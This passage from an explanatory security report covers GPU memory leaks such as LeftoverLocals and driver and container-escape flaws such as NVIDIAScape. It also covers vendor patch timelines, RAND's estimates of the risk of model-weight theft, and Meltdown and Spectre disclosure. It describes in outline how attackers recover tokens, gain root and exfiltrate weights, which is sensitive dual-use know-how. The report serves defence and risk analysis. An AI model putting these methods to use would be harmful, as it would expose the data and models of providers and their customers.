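2. The attacker copies the input to the model's last layer. This layer multiplies a list of numbers, only about 4 kilobytes long, by 128 megabytes of weights to work out the next token. The whole list fits in local memory, so the attacker can repeat the multiplication with the downloaded weights and get the same token.

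Repeating the second step for each token recovered the answer as the model generated it, with some errors. The attacker missed a token if its program ran at the wrong moment and got a duplicate if it ran twice in a row. Damaged data sometimes produced a related word, such as "Facebook" in place of a similar name. The paper includes an example of the recovered text but no error rate.

The researchers also made the attack easier for the demonstration by replacing one multiplication routine in llama.cpp, the program that ran the model, with a more conventional version. They say a more complex method would work without this change. The second step would fail against a private model, because the attacker couldn't download its weights, and the leftover data alone is too incomplete to replace them.

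### Which devices leaked

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested 11 devices with GPUs from seven manufacturers. The CERT Coordination Center, which helps researchers and manufacturers coordinate disclosures, published the flaw on 16 January 2024. By early February, the situation was as follows:

| Manufacturer | Test results | Response |
|---|---|---|
| Apple | Leaks on an iPhone 12 Pro, an iPad Air and an M2 MacBook Air | Fixes in A17 and M3 chips and on the iPad; the MacBook still leaked in January 2024 |
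| Qualcomm | Leaks on two Android phones | Firmware update for some devices |
| AMD | Leaks on two graphics cards and one integrated GPU | Still investigating |
| Imagination | No leak on the device tested, but Google found others that leaked | Driver update in December 2023 |
| NVIDIA | No leak | Said its devices were not affected |
| Arm | Some leftover values, but no confirmed leak | Said its devices were not affected |
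| Intel | No leak | Did not reply |

NVIDIA may have avoided the flaw because earlier researchers had found similar leaks on its GPUs. This matters for AI because NVIDIA makes most of the accelerators in data centres.

An attacker also has to share a GPU with the victim. The researchers saw the leak on Linux servers with several users, including between containers. They thought large cloud providers were less likely to be vulnerable, because they usually give each customer a whole GPU or a separate partition. On phones, the researchers couldn't run the attacking app in the background, so it had to be on screen beside the victim's app or switch places with it quickly. Websites couldn't exploit the flaw because WebGPU, the browser's interface to the GPU, clears local memory before a program uses it.

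### AMD's optional fix

Mesa, a widely used set of open-source graphics drivers, already cleared local memory after each computing program on AMD GPUs. Clearing protects the data only if no other program can run before it finishes. Mesa used a separate GPU program to clear the memory, so an attacker's program could run between the two and copy the data.

AMD's *GPU Memory Leaks* describes a fix, a new operating mode that prevents programs from running in parallel on the GPU and clears data between them. The mode is off by default, probably because AMD expects it to slow down GPUs that several programs share, and an administrator has to switch it on.

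On Linux, a small GPU program called a cleaner shader can do the clearing. In *drm/amdgpu/gfx10*, Shanmugam (2025) added one that erases local memory and registers on an older family of AMD GPUs.

Sorensen and Khlaaf tested only consumer hardware from AMD, but the company's bulletin also covers its Instinct data-centre accelerators. In May 2024, four months after disclosure, AMD released a driver update that separates virtual machines on the MI300X. The equivalent update for the older MI210 came out in June 2025. The researchers had found the leak on a card in the RX 6000 series, but when AMD last revised the bulletin, in July 2025, Windows drivers for that series were not due until October, 21 months after disclosure.

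An AMD GPU with current drivers can therefore still leak if its administrator hasn't turned on the new mode. Qualcomm's update covered only some devices. Apple may have fixed the M2 MacBook since the last test in January 2024.

Developers can protect their own programs by writing zeros to local memory before each GPU program ends, but the compiler, which translates the source code for the GPU, may remove these instructions because nothing appears to use the zeros. Much of the code that runs AI models is also inside specialised libraries that most developers can't easily change.

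### Leftovers in other kinds of memory

A GPU can leave data in its registers as well as in local memory. AMD's *Uninitialized GPU Register Access* covers an attack that read leftover pixels from registers, and recommends the same optional mode.

AMD's Linux drivers had a potentially more serious flaw in how they handled global memory, the GPU's main memory. Global memory holds gigabytes of data, including the weights and the KV cache, compared with a few megabytes in local memory. AMD's *Cross-Process GPU Memory Disclosure*, first published in February 2025, says a malicious program could read data another program had left in global memory on the same GPU. The flaw's severity score was 6.5, or medium. AMD says its Instinct accelerators were not affected, and Linux developers fixed the flaw in kernel version 6.10.

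Virtual machines can also leave data behind. In a May bulletin, AMD (2026) described GPU firmware that didn't properly clean up registers shared by several virtual machines. An attacker with administrator rights in one virtual machine could reach those registers. The flaw affected the MI300X and MI325X, among others, and had a severity score of 4.6. AMD's security processor also had a leftover-data flaw, which AMD (2025) scored at 2.8.

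Fixing one leak doesn't fix the others, because different software is responsible for each kind of memory. A GPU program can clear local memory, for example, but the driver has to clear global memory before reassigning it, and firmware may control shared registers.

### How driver bugs expose the host

The GPU's driver is part of the host's kernel, so a mistake in it can expose the whole machine. Programs send requests to the driver, for example to reserve memory. NVIDIA designed these requests for its own libraries, but the security company Quarkslab notes that programs without special privileges can also send most of them.

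A common mistake, called use-after-free, is to keep using memory after releasing it. Suppose a driver stores a record at location 5,000 and later releases that location but keeps the address. An attacker who can write to location 5,000 can then put a false record there, and the driver will use it as if it were the original.

Quarkslab searched NVIDIA's Linux driver by hand and found a flaw of this kind, CVE-2025-23280. The driver kept a shared list of temporary records for the requests it was handling. A second bug let an ordinary program crash the driver partway through a request. The kernel then freed the memory holding that request's record, but the list still pointed to it. Quarkslab's program filled that memory with its own data, which let it read and write kernel memory.

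The attacker needed only to run an ordinary program on the machine. Access to kernel memory would let the attacker reach other users' data, including weights, prompts and keys in host memory. However, Quarkslab demonstrated the attack on a laptop and used its webcam to control where data went in memory. Most servers don't have a webcam, so an attacker there would need another way to control this placement.

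NVIDIA fixed both bugs in October 2025. Quarkslab points out that NVIDIA changed the unsafe way of storing records in only one part of the driver. Other parts may still be vulnerable if someone finds another way to make them crash, but Quarkslab didn't test this.

Drivers also often fail to check that data fits into the space available. GPUBreach exploited such a missing check in NVIDIA's driver. AMD's May 2026 bulletin lists another, CVE-2025-54517, with a severity score of 8.5. An AMD driver for sharing GPUs among virtual machines could write past the end of its memory area while handling a request for diagnostic data. A user with an ordinary account on the machine could exploit this to gain higher privileges, which would probably give them access to other users' data.

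A race is a bug in which the result depends on the timing of two operations. For example, a driver might check that a request for 10 bytes fits into the available space, then read the size again when it copies the data. If another request changes the size to 1,000 in between, the driver copies 1,000 bytes without checking that they fit.

The same AMD driver had a real race condition, CVE-2025-52532, in which two simultaneous requests could use the same variable and cause the driver to overwrite neighbouring memory. AMD scored it only 2.0 because it is difficult to exploit and AMD expects it to cause a crash rather than a leak. But Cybersecurity Help's *Multiple vulnerabilities in NVIDIA GPU Display Drivers* (2026) lists a race condition in NVIDIA's Linux driver that could disclose sensitive information to a user who already has high privileges.

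Smaller drivers would leave less room for such mistakes. Manufacturers can shrink a driver by moving work to the GPU's firmware, but then some of the mistakes will be in the firmware. A provider could also block requests that its customers don't need, such as requests for diagnostic data. The block list would probably be difficult to maintain, because NVIDIA's closed-source libraries determine which requests a program sends, and an update may change them.

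### NVIDIAScape: from a container to the host

Many AI services let customers upload their own containers. Containers normally can't use the host's GPU by themselves, so operators install NVIDIA's Container Toolkit, which connects them to the GPU and its driver. In July 2025, Wiz's *NVIDIAScape* described a flaw in this toolkit, CVE-2025-23266, with a severity score of 9.0, rated critical.

When a container starts, the toolkit runs a helper program on the host as root. The helper accepted some settings from the container's own files. With a three-line container build file, an attacker could change one of these settings and make the helper load the attacker's code, which then ran on the host as root.

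The attacker had to get a malicious container to run on a vulnerable host. On a service that accepts customers' containers, anyone with an account could do this. On other systems, an attacker could trick a developer into using the container or tamper with a collection of containers that the victim trusts. The host didn't need to be reachable from the internet.

Once in control of the host, the attacker could read or change the data and models of every other customer on the same machine.

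Wiz had reported a similar flaw in the same toolkit in 2024, and says it had used comparable container escapes to reach sensitive customer data at two cloud companies, Replicate and DigitalOcean. Wiz, which sells products that find such flaws, calls the 2025 one a systemic risk that affects thousands of organisations, but it doesn't say how many of them ran customers' containers on shared hosts.

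Wiz advises operators to supplement containers with at least one stronger barrier, such as a virtual machine. If each customer's containers run in a separate virtual machine, an attacker who escapes from a container gets control of only their own virtual machine.

Flaws also affect virtual machines, especially those that share a GPU. According to *Security Bulletin* (2026), an unofficial copy of an NVIDIA notice from January 2026, a malicious guest could trigger a use-after-free in the software that divides NVIDIA GPUs among virtual machines. AMD's May 2026 bulletin includes a flaw with a severity score of 8.8 that could let a guest access another guest's image-decoding hardware and possibly read and change that guest's data. Giving each virtual machine a whole GPU avoids flaws in the sharing software.

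### Firmware and secure boot

AMD's chips contain a small security processor with its own firmware. CVE-2023-31317, another flaw in the May 2026 bulletin, was a missing bounds check in this processor and had a score of 8.8. An attacker with an ordinary account on the machine could potentially use it to read or write protected memory and run their own code there. AMD doesn't specify what data this would expose. The flaw affected the MI210 and MI250 accelerators, where AMD fixed it in September 2025.

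NVIDIA has also had to fix firmware in large AI servers. In March 2025, it published a high-severity security bulletin for the management controller on its eight-GPU Hopper boards. A year later, it released new firmware for the B300, one of its current data-centre GPUs. Vulners, a database of security flaws, gives the B300 bulletin a score of 5.9.

Manufacturers protect firmware by signing it. With secure boot, code built into the chip checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, which then checks the next, and so on. This stops attackers from installing their own firmware, which could otherwise remain on a rented GPU and spy on later customers. The chip must also reject older signed versions, or an attacker could reinstall one with a known flaw.

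Secure boot doesn't protect against bugs in genuine firmware or a faulty signature check. AMD's bulletin lists a flaw in a tool that controls the lights on graphics cards. The tool didn't properly verify a signature, so an attacker could have run a malicious file with high privileges.

The first piece of code in this chain also has to be permanent, because an attacker who could replace it could remove all the later checks. But then the manufacturer can't correct it either. AMD plans no fix for CVE-2024-21950, a flaw in the remote management firmware of its MI300A, MI300X, MI308X and MI325X accelerators, because the affected code is locked at the factory.

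This flaw is minor, with a score of 1.8. An attacker must already have high privileges and can read only a small area of memory. AMD says this firmware contains no GPU data that the flaw could expose. A similar flaw that exposed keys would be much worse, because the only complete fix might be to replace the hardware.

### How quickly vendors fix flaws

The time from report to fix varies widely. Wiz reported NVIDIAScape on 17 May 2025 at Pwn2Own, a hacking competition, and NVIDIA published its bulletin 59 days later. Some fixes for AMD's accelerators took much longer. AMD had a fix for a security processor flaw in its workstation cards in May 2022, but it lists September 2025 as the date of the fix for the MI210 and MI250.

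AMD often releases a fix long before it describes the flaw. The fix for the image-decoding flaw came out in December 2024, 17 months before the bulletin. The delay gives customers time to update before attackers learn about the flaw, but customers who don't know that an update fixes a serious flaw may put off installing it.

The May 2026 bulletin covers 21 flaws, of which eight have high scores, seven medium and six low. AMD found 16 of them itself, which is encouraging because it means the company is looking for mistakes in its own products.

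NVIDIA published a driver bulletin the same month. TechRadar's *Nvidia tells users to update GPU drivers now or face possible attack* lists 14 flaws, most with high severity scores, while Cybersecurity Help lists 15. The most serious, CVE-2026-24187, was a use-after-free in the Linux driver. According to the UAE Cyber Security Council, it scored 8.8 and could let an attacker gain higher privileges and run code.

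Cybersecurity Help, however, rates all 15 flaws as low on its own scale. It lists local access as the way to exploit them, so an attacker must already be able to run a program on the machine. A low rating may be reasonable for a company whose staff are the only users of its servers, but a cloud provider gives every customer that access.

The tracking site stack.watch lists 174 flaws in NVIDIA products for 2025 and 418 for 2026 up to 17 November. The average severity score rose from 6.7 to 7.3. These figures don't show that the drivers became less secure, because they cover all of NVIDIA's products, and many of the recent entries concern software for training models or managing clusters. More thorough searching would also raise the count.

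A fix protects a machine only after its operator installs it, and updating a driver usually interrupts the programs using the GPU. In *NVIDIA GPU Display Driver Security Bulletin (CVE-2026-24187)*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, the operator of a financial company's GPU servers asked whether the update was mandatory on a network with no outside connection. The operator had no NVIDIA support licence, and Dell, the server manufacturer, had referred the question to NVIDIA. Isolation makes an attack less likely but doesn't stop a malicious employee or a contaminated container brought into the network.

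NVIDIA said it would publish bulletins on GitHub in machine-readable formats from 1 October 2026. That should make it easier for operators to check automatically for missing updates.

### Evidence of real attacks

There appears to be no public case of a thief using any of these flaws to steal model weights or prompts. Attackers have exploited flaws in phones' GPU drivers, but they did it to spy on the phones' owners. Wiz reached customers' data at Replicate and DigitalOcean, but it was doing security research.

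Official records contain little information about what happened after disclosure. In MITRE's *CVE-2025-23266*, CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists exploitation of NVIDIAScape as "none", but it made that assessment on 18 July 2025, one day after Wiz published its description. OpenCVE's *CVE-2025-23280* (2025) shows the same entry for the flaw that Quarkslab found, also from around the time of publication, so neither assessment rules out later attacks.

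Victims might not notice an attack. GPUs don't record when a program reads leftover local memory, so an attack using LeftoverLocals would leave almost no evidence, and an attacker who takes over a host can delete its logs. NVIDIAScape is a more plausible tool for real thieves than most hardware side channels because it was easy to use, worked on many systems and gave access to whole files.

### CloakLM: scrambling the weights

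Jain and colleagues designed CloakLM to defend against attackers who obtain a raw copy of GPU memory or of the data crossing the PCIe link. They cite two earlier attacks of this kind, Hermes, which reconstructed neural networks exactly from PCIe traffic, and TunnelS, which copied GPU memory through the PCIe link while the link was otherwise idle.

Such attacks are easier because AI software stores weights in large continuous blocks, in the order in which the model uses them, so an attacker can work out from a raw copy where each layer begins. CloakLM, by Jain and colleagues, makes this harder by limiting the PCIe capacity available for copying data, changing the order of weights within and between layers, and moving the underlying memory pages to scattered locations. The program that runs the model keeps a map of the weights' locations so it can still find them.

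If the software divides a 16-gigabyte model into 2-megabyte pages, there are about 8,000 pieces, too many for an attacker to try every order. But if the victim's model is an adapted version of a public one, most of its weights may have changed only slightly, so the attacker could find where the pieces belong by comparing them with the original. A private model trained from scratch should be harder to reassemble.

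CloakLM would be little help against the worst flaws in drivers and containers. An attacker who used NVIDIAScape to become root could read CloakLM's map or copy the original weight files. CloakLM probably wouldn't stop LeftoverLocals either, because that attack copied numbers the GPU had already loaded in the right order for its calculations.

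## Expert estimates of the risk to model weights

No one is publicly known to have stolen a large model through a hardware flaw, so estimates of that risk rest on expert judgement, and experts disagree. Some consider side channels far too slow to extract billions of weights, although attacks such as GPUBreach read memory directly and seem to avoid that limit. Many security specialists worry more about bribed employees and stolen passwords. The main collection of these judgements is *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 study by the American research organisation RAND.

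### How long a theft takes

Much of the disagreement stems from the size of the weights. A model with a trillion weights of one byte each takes up a terabyte. At a leak rate of 1 kilobyte per second, copying it would take about 32 years, and the developer would have replaced the model many times by then.

Some attackers need to steal only an adapter, the small set of LoRA weights that Horvath and colleagues had in mind as a target for Kraken. An adapter is small because it stores the change to each large matrix as the product of two thin ones. A 4,096 by 4,096 matrix has about 16.8 million weights, while two thin matrices of 4,096 by 8 and 8 by 4,096 have a total of 65,536. An adapter for 150 such large matrices has just under 10 million weights, or about 20 megabytes at two bytes per weight.

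| Secret | At 1 kilobyte per second | At 503 kilobytes per second, Meltdown's best | At about 180 megabytes per second, GPUBreach's copying speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| A trillion one-byte weights | 32 years | 23 days | 1.5 hours |
| A 20-megabyte adapter | 5.6 hours | 40 seconds | 0.1 seconds |
| A 32-byte key | 0.03 seconds | Under a millisecond | Under a millisecond |

These times apply only to attacks that read stored bytes. Inferring each weight from radio emissions is much slower. At BarraCUDA's six minutes of computing per weight, one graphics card would need more than a century to recover even the adapter. A thousand cards would need about six weeks, plus the time to record the traces. Nobody has shown that the method works on adapters.

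But a thief may not need the whole model. RAND warns that models still perform fairly well with only four bits per weight, and that a quarter of a mixture-of-experts model might be enough to provide dangerous capabilities. Together, these reductions would cut the terabyte to 125 gigabytes and the 32 years to four. RAND therefore advises defenders to assume that a model's effective size is at least ten times smaller than its actual size.

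### Exact weights and working copies

Rakin considers an exact copy of a large network practically impossible to obtain through existing side channels, and argued on Computer Architecture Today in April 2026 that attackers should aim for a working copy instead. A working copy only needs to give the same outputs as the original for the inputs the attacker cares about. An attacker who wants to analyse contracts, for example, doesn't need the copy to write the same poems as the original.

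The attacker would first identify the architecture. Side channels have often revealed this, and it is easier to find when the victim has used a known design such as Llama. The attacker would next collect coarse facts about the weights, such as how many are zero, how many bits each one has, and which are negative, and then train a substitute model that fits these facts. Rakin concedes that this last step usually assumes the attacker has part of the original training data, which may be unrealistic.

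Coarse facts about the weights may not help much with a very large model. The share of zeros in each layer amounts to a few hundred numbers, which would leak in seconds but reveal little about a trillion weights. The sign of every weight would reveal far more, but a trillion signs are 125 gigabytes of data, which would take four years to leak at 1 kilobyte per second. Rakin doesn't estimate how much training such facts would save.

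Distillation, which means training a model on the original model's answers, probably contributes the most to making a substitute, and it needs no hardware flaw. Mohammadi and colleagues mention suspicions that the Chinese company DeepSeek copied OpenAI's models, but say no definitive evidence has confirmed a theft.

Ordinary queries can also reveal some exact weights. RAND cites researchers who used normal customer access to extract several OpenAI models' embedding matrices (the tables that turn tokens into lists of numbers). Some of the experts RAND interviewed thought it would be very easy to extend this to a whole model, while others thought it obviously infeasible.

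An approximate copy that works may be enough for a competitor who wants to sell a similar service. Exact weights are more valuable to someone who wants everything the original can do, including abilities the thief didn't think to test. They also let an attacker look for inputs that fool the original model, because the stolen model and the original have the same weaknesses.

### Reading memory directly

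Rakin's argument doesn't apply to attacks such as GPUBreach, which read the weights directly. In these attacks, a model with more weights takes longer to copy but isn't harder to attack.

The best objection is that no published Rowhammer attack has worked on the HBM GPUs that run the largest models. A terabyte of weights would also take at least four of the 288-gigabyte GPUs in NVIDIA's B300 server, and the attacker would have to read the memory of each one. If the developer doesn't share its machines, the attacker first needs another way to run a program on them.

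For a large AI service, a flaw in ordinary software is probably a more realistic way to read weights directly than Rowhammer. NVIDIAScape, for example, gave attackers control of the host, and an attacker with that control can copy the weight files.

The thief still has to get the data out. Sending a terabyte over a 1-gigabit-per-second connection takes only a little more than two hours, but a transfer that large should be easy to notice if anyone is monitoring the network.

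### What a stolen key unlocks

A slow channel can lead to the theft of a whole model if it leaks the key that decrypts the weights. Suppose a developer keeps an encrypted copy of its weights on a backup server, and the key passes through a host's memory whenever the model loads. A channel as slow as VMScape's could leak that key if it were in memory that the attack can reach.

The thief would still need several other things:

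- The encrypted file, which is as large as the model. The slow channel is no help here, so the thief needs access to the backup server or the network.
- The right key for that copy. A careful developer uses different keys for different copies, and may encrypt those keys with another key.
- The model's architecture and software that can run it. RAND considers the architecture harder to keep secret than the weights, and says a thief might be able to infer it from them.
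- Enough computing power to use the model. The study put this at less than half a cent per thousand tokens, a tiny expense compared with training.

A thief can steal the encrypted file and its key in either order, so they can copy the file today and wait years for a chance to steal the key. Changing the key after the file is stolen doesn't protect the thief's copy, because the old key still opens it. Developers therefore have to guard encrypted copies almost as carefully as readable ones.

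A stolen login key is less useful because it works only on the live system. The operator can cancel it, and any download limits still apply.

Developers can reduce the risk by keeping keys out of ordinary host memory. RAND recommends creating keys inside a confidential-computing environment and keeping them there. The environment would also have to resist physical taps, but TEE.fail showed that current server processors don't.

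### How RAND collected its estimates

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts. Fourteen were senior staff at leading AI companies, including eight in information security. Another six worked on information security for national security agencies. The rest were industry specialists, independent AI experts and two experts on insider threats.

The researchers defined five classes of attacker by skill and budget, and listed 38 ways to steal weights or get closer to them. They found real examples of most of these, though often from thefts of other data. They included a method without a public example if most of the experts who commented thought it likely, or if several said it had already happened in secret.

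Next, they scored the feasibility of each route for each class of attacker, from 1 (low) to 5 (high). A score describes the chance that a single operation succeeds against an average technology company with basic security. The experts commented on draft scores and later discussed them in workshops. Because some gave only ranges or verbal comments, the final scores are rough summaries rather than calculated averages.

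RAND's scores for some of the most relevant routes are:

| Route | Amateur (up to $1,000) | Skilled individual (up to $10,000) | Criminal group or insider (up to $1 million) | Leading state-backed group (up to $10 million) | Top-priority state operation (up to $1 billion) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tricking employees | 3 | 4 | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Exploiting software that the victim has not updated | 3 | 4 | 4 | 5 | 5 |
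| Bribing employees | 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Finding a less secure copy | 2 | 2 | 3 | 5 | 5 |
| Flaws in AI software and hardware | 1 | 2 | 4 | 4 | 5 |
| Known flaws without a complete patch | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Distillation | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 |
| Side channels | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Breaking into protected hardware | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Hardware flaws appear in several rows. The study lists LeftoverLocals as an example of flaws in AI software and hardware, and Meltdown and Spectre as examples of known flaws without a complete patch. Both rows also cover many ordinary software bugs, which are probably the main reason for their higher scores. The study therefore has no single score for hardware attacks.

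The scores for side channels are low, even though RAND counts an attack as successful if it only brings the thief closer to the weights, for example by revealing a key. The scores would be lower if they measured the theft of a complete model, since RAND reports that many people consider it infeasible to leak full weights through a side channel. Side channels were also among the routes on which the experts disagreed most.

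### Employees, passwords and ordinary bugs

The strongest argument that hardware attacks matter little is that thieves have much easier options. Tricking an employee scores 3 even for an amateur with $1,000. An employee with access to the weights doesn't need to infer or decrypt anything and may know which alarms to avoid. The experts broadly agreed that insiders were a major risk.

Past breaches support this argument. According to RAND, Lapsus$, a loose group that included teenagers, got into Microsoft, NVIDIA and other companies with targeted phishing and similar tricks. Microsoft also accidentally exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data in 2023 through a link with overly broad permissions. That is as much data as 38 models with a trillion one-byte weights each, and downloading it would have taken no special skill. RAND counts one or two cases in which a leading model of its time leaked,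 and attributes neither to a hardware flaw.

The argument is convincing for companies with weak security. But if a developer trains its staff, restricts access and updates its software, the easy routes become harder and a well-funded attacker has more reason to try hardware. RAND says that protection against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another. The categories can also overlap. An employee allowed to run programs on a GPU server but not to read the weights could use a hardware flaw to get them.

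Reducing the number of people with access would make insider theft harder. Some of the experts said weights could not be secure unless that number fell to a few dozen at most. Others said such a cut was unnecessary or impossible. The disagreement also matters for hardware security, because anyone who can run code near the weights is a possible attacker.

### The five security levels

RAND turned its scores into five security levels, SL1 to SL5, one for each class of attacker. Each level includes the measures from the levels below it. The table lists those that bear most directly on hardware flaws:

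| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Measures relevant to hardware |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Processors with built-in protection against common attacks |
| SL2 | Skilled individuals making a moderate effort | Encryption keys in a dedicated management system |
| SL3 | Criminal groups and insiders | No sharing of machines with other organisations; rapid firmware and microcode updates |
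| SL4 | Most ordinary operations by leading states | Confidential computing; separate rooms; hardware limits on outgoing data |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | Added noise and delays; constant response times; mathematical verification of key hardware |

A defence against an attack route normally belongs to the lowest security level at which that route scores more than 1. Side channels first score above 1 for leading state-backed groups, so most defences against them begin at SL4. But a developer at SL3 has already blocked most attacks by co-tenants, because it no longer shares machines with other customers.

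SL4 calls for confidential computing that withstands physical attacks. RAND noted in 2024 that confidential computing for GPUs did not, and suggested using a version that did once one became available. SL5 was not achievable at the time, and RAND expected that reaching it would require years of development and probably help from national security agencies.

### Limits on outgoing data

An attacker who can read a terabyte in two hours must still get it out of the system, so RAND proposes limiting how much data can leave. At SL3, researchers who run their own code on the weights would together be able to take out less than 1 per cent of the model's size per year. At SL4, hardware such as a deliberately slow cable would limit all outgoing data to a small share of the model's size, for example 5 per cent per year.

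Under the 5 per cent limit, sending out a terabyte would take 20 years. A thief who wanted only the most useful 125 gigabytes would need two and a half years, even if the system sent nothing else. The limit works against every method of reading the weights, including those nobody has discovered yet.

Some of the experts considered this proposal extremely useful and easy to tolerate, while others thought it would be ineffective and would seriously disrupt normal work. The critics have a point. Five per cent of a terabyte per year is about 1,600 bytes per second, or roughly 400 tokens of English text per second. A busy AI server can probably generate more than that, so a popular service would need many separate servers, each with its own limit. If a thief could collect data from all of them, the protection would be much weaker.

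Such limits also don't stop the theft of a key. At 400 kilobytes per hour, RAND's example allowance for SL3, a 32-byte key could be sent in a third of a second. But the limits would stop the thief from removing the encrypted weights over the same connection, so the thief would have to find a copy stored somewhere else.

### What has changed since 2024

The RAND scores predate GPUHammer, GPUBreach and TEE.fail. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extends the framework to the methods and design knowledge that improve models. Its levels supplement the 2024 levels for weights.

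Their study affects the argument about slow channels because an important idea, unlike a model's weights, may fit into a short document. At 1 kilobyte per second, 50 kilobytes of notes would leak in 50 seconds if they were in memory that an attacker could read. Such an idea could also be valuable, because a thief with the right methods might be able to train a competing model without stealing any weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues say better methods halved the computing power needed for a given level of performance about every eight months between 2012 and 2023.

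The experts in that study considered human routes, including careless conversations, highly feasible for every class of attacker. This is a stronger warning than in 2024, when bribery scored only 1 for amateurs and skilled individuals. The new ratings don't mean that weights are easier to steal, because people can memorize an idea but not a terabyte of weights.

It is less clear what AI developers defend against. Anthropic, in its Responsible Scaling Policy, and OpenAI, in its Preparedness Framework, both promised in 2023 to provide stronger security for more dangerous models. Policies of this type often name the attackers that a model should withstand. In 2024, RAND said the two documents hadn't yet set out concrete plans for security measures. Both companies have since revised them, so the criticism may be out of date. In 2026, Brass-Gershovich and colleagues could say only that most leading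 developers "might already be implementing" the measures at the lower levels for protecting ideas.

Customers and regulators also learn little about hardware security from a developer's promise to stop a certain class of attacker. By RAND's scores, a developer could claim to withstand criminal groups without any specific defence against side channels. Customers and regulators would learn more if developers stated whether they share machines, where they keep their keys and how much data can leave their servers.

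### What could change the estimates

Expert scores can't show how often attacks happen. Many of the most capable attackers are states, and several national security experts told RAND that most of the state attacks they knew of had never become public. Readers can't check that claim. RAND says its assessments may underestimate the threat.

The researchers' handling of evidence may also raise some scores. They disregarded an expert's view if known cases contradicted it, for example if the expert called an attack infeasible but others had already carried it out. This is sensible, but known cases can only correct scores that are too low, because no case can prove an attack infeasible.

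It is also unclear what a low score means for a company that faces many attempts, because the study doesn't translate its scores into percentages. If each attempt had a 2 per cent chance of success and the attempts were independent, an attacker who tried 100 times would have an 87 per cent chance of succeeding at least once. The chance would probably be lower in practice, since repeated attacks on one company are rarely independent and a defence that stops the first will often stop the next.

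New experiments could settle some of the technical questions. Recovering every layer of a trained language model through a side channel would refute Rakin's claim about scale. To test how much coarse leaked facts help an attacker, researchers could train two substitute models with the same number of queries and give those facts to only one. If both performed equally well, the facts would be of little help.

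For direct memory reads, the most important test is whether Rowhammer can flip useful bits in current HBM with ECC enabled. A single success would make the threat to large AI services much more serious. Failures would be reassuring only if several groups had tested many cards with hammering patterns designed for that memory.

Developers could compare hardware attacks with other routes by hiring a skilled team to steal a model using any method, and publishing which route it chose. RAND already recommends such attempts at SL4. If these teams kept succeeding with phishing and forgotten backups, spending more on hardware defences would be hard to justify. A forensic report that traced a real theft to a key leaked by hardware would be a strong reason to spend more.

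## Disclosure cases: why one flaw reaches every country

RAND's estimates concern one developer protecting one set of weights. But other companies, including foreign competitors, use the same kinds of chips in their servers. A government that learns of a flaw in these chips may be tempted to keep it secret and use it against a rival.

The case against hiding a flaw from a rival country starts with the small number of chip designs in use. If two countries use the same design, both have the flaw, and it usually lasts until owners replace the hardware, which takes years. A government often can't get its own country's machines properly fixed without telling the manufacturer, whose patch then reaches customers everywhere. A government that hides the flaw therefore leaves its own companies, and perhaps its own agencies, exposed to anyone else who finds it.

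### The same chips in most countries

Horn and his colleagues at Google reported Meltdown and Spectre to just three companies, Intel, AMD and Arm, which together make or license the designs of nearly all the processors in the world's computers, servers and phones. Meltdown potentially affected almost every Intel processor since 1995, according to the discoverers' website, *Meltdown and Spectre*, although the researchers had tested only models released since 2011.

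The supply of AI accelerators is also concentrated. In 2024, the investment bank Mizuho Securities estimated NVIDIA's share of the market at 70 to 95 per cent. TSMC in Taiwan manufactures NVIDIA's and AMD's data-centre GPUs and Google's TPUs. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make nearly all the world's HBM, so a weakness in one company's HBM could affect competing accelerators.

A flaw is often less widespread than market shares suggest, because it affects only some models. GPUThor, for example, flipped bits on only some of the NVIDIA cards tested.

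There is better evidence that hardware flaws last for years. Six months after the Meltdown and Spectre flaws were disclosed, Art Manion, an analyst at the CERT Coordination Center, told the US Senate that most of them would need new processors for a full fix (Manion, 2018, *Written Testimony of Art Manion*). Seven years later, researchers used an Intel flaw from the same period to steal a key in Google's cloud.

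### Several teams found the flaws at once

A government that hides a flaw also relies on nobody else finding it. In 2017, several teams found Meltdown and Spectre within months of one another. *Spectre and Meltdown*, by Horn, Kocher and colleagues, credits Meltdown to Horn, two researchers at the German company Cyberus Technology and four at Graz University of Technology. Horn and a group around the independent researcher Paul Kocher found Spectre separately.

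Intel told the Graz team that they were the fourth to report this kind of attack, according to a Wired article that Gruber (2018) quotes. Kocher called the timing a "crazy coincidence" and said that someone could have found the flaws years earlier.

Anders Fogh, whose ideas contributed to the discovery of Meltdown, gives a different explanation in *Behind the scenes of a bug collision* (2018). He argues that many research groups had built up knowledge about processor security over several years, until they knew enough to find the flaws. This seems more convincing than coincidence. The reports all came within a few months, even though processors had contained the flaws for about two decades and, as Manion notes, researchers had discussed the underlying problem as early as 1995.

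If Fogh is right, a government can't assume that a flaw will stay hidden just because it has so far. If a rival had a 20 per cent chance each year of finding a flaw independently, it would have a 67 per cent chance of finding it over the five years a server might remain in use. Nobody knows the real rate, and it probably rises sharply once researchers start studying the right part of a chip.

### Who knew before January 2018

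Google's Project Zero reported the flaws on 1 June 2017 and gave the chip companies its usual 90 days to fix them. AMD said that Google extended the deadline twice, first to 3 January 2018 and then to 9 January (Nellis, 2018, *Intel did not tell U.S. cyber officials about chip flaws until*).

Members of the House of Representatives wrote that fewer than ten companies took part in the original disclosure, as Defense Daily reported. Within ten days, Arm also told the companies that design their own processors on its architecture, so that they could check their designs. Companies that use Arm's finished designs learned about the flaws only in January, according to Arm's chief marketing officer (Kim, 2018, *Testimony of Joyce Kim*).

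Intel gave selected computer makers and cloud companies advance notice of the chip flaw. Fox Business' *Intel warned Chinese companies of chip flaw before U.S. Government*, a reprint of a Wall Street Journal report, names Microsoft, Amazon and the Chinese computer maker Lenovo among them. An anonymous source told the newspaper that Alibaba, China's largest cloud company, also knew. Senator John Thune, who chaired the Senate Commerce Committee, later said that the Chinese company Huawei had known as well.

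The US Department of Homeland Security, which warns the public about such flaws, learned about them from news reports on 3 January. Rob Joyce, the White House cybersecurity coordinator, said the National Security Agency (NSA) hadn't known either. The CERT Coordination Center had no advance notice.

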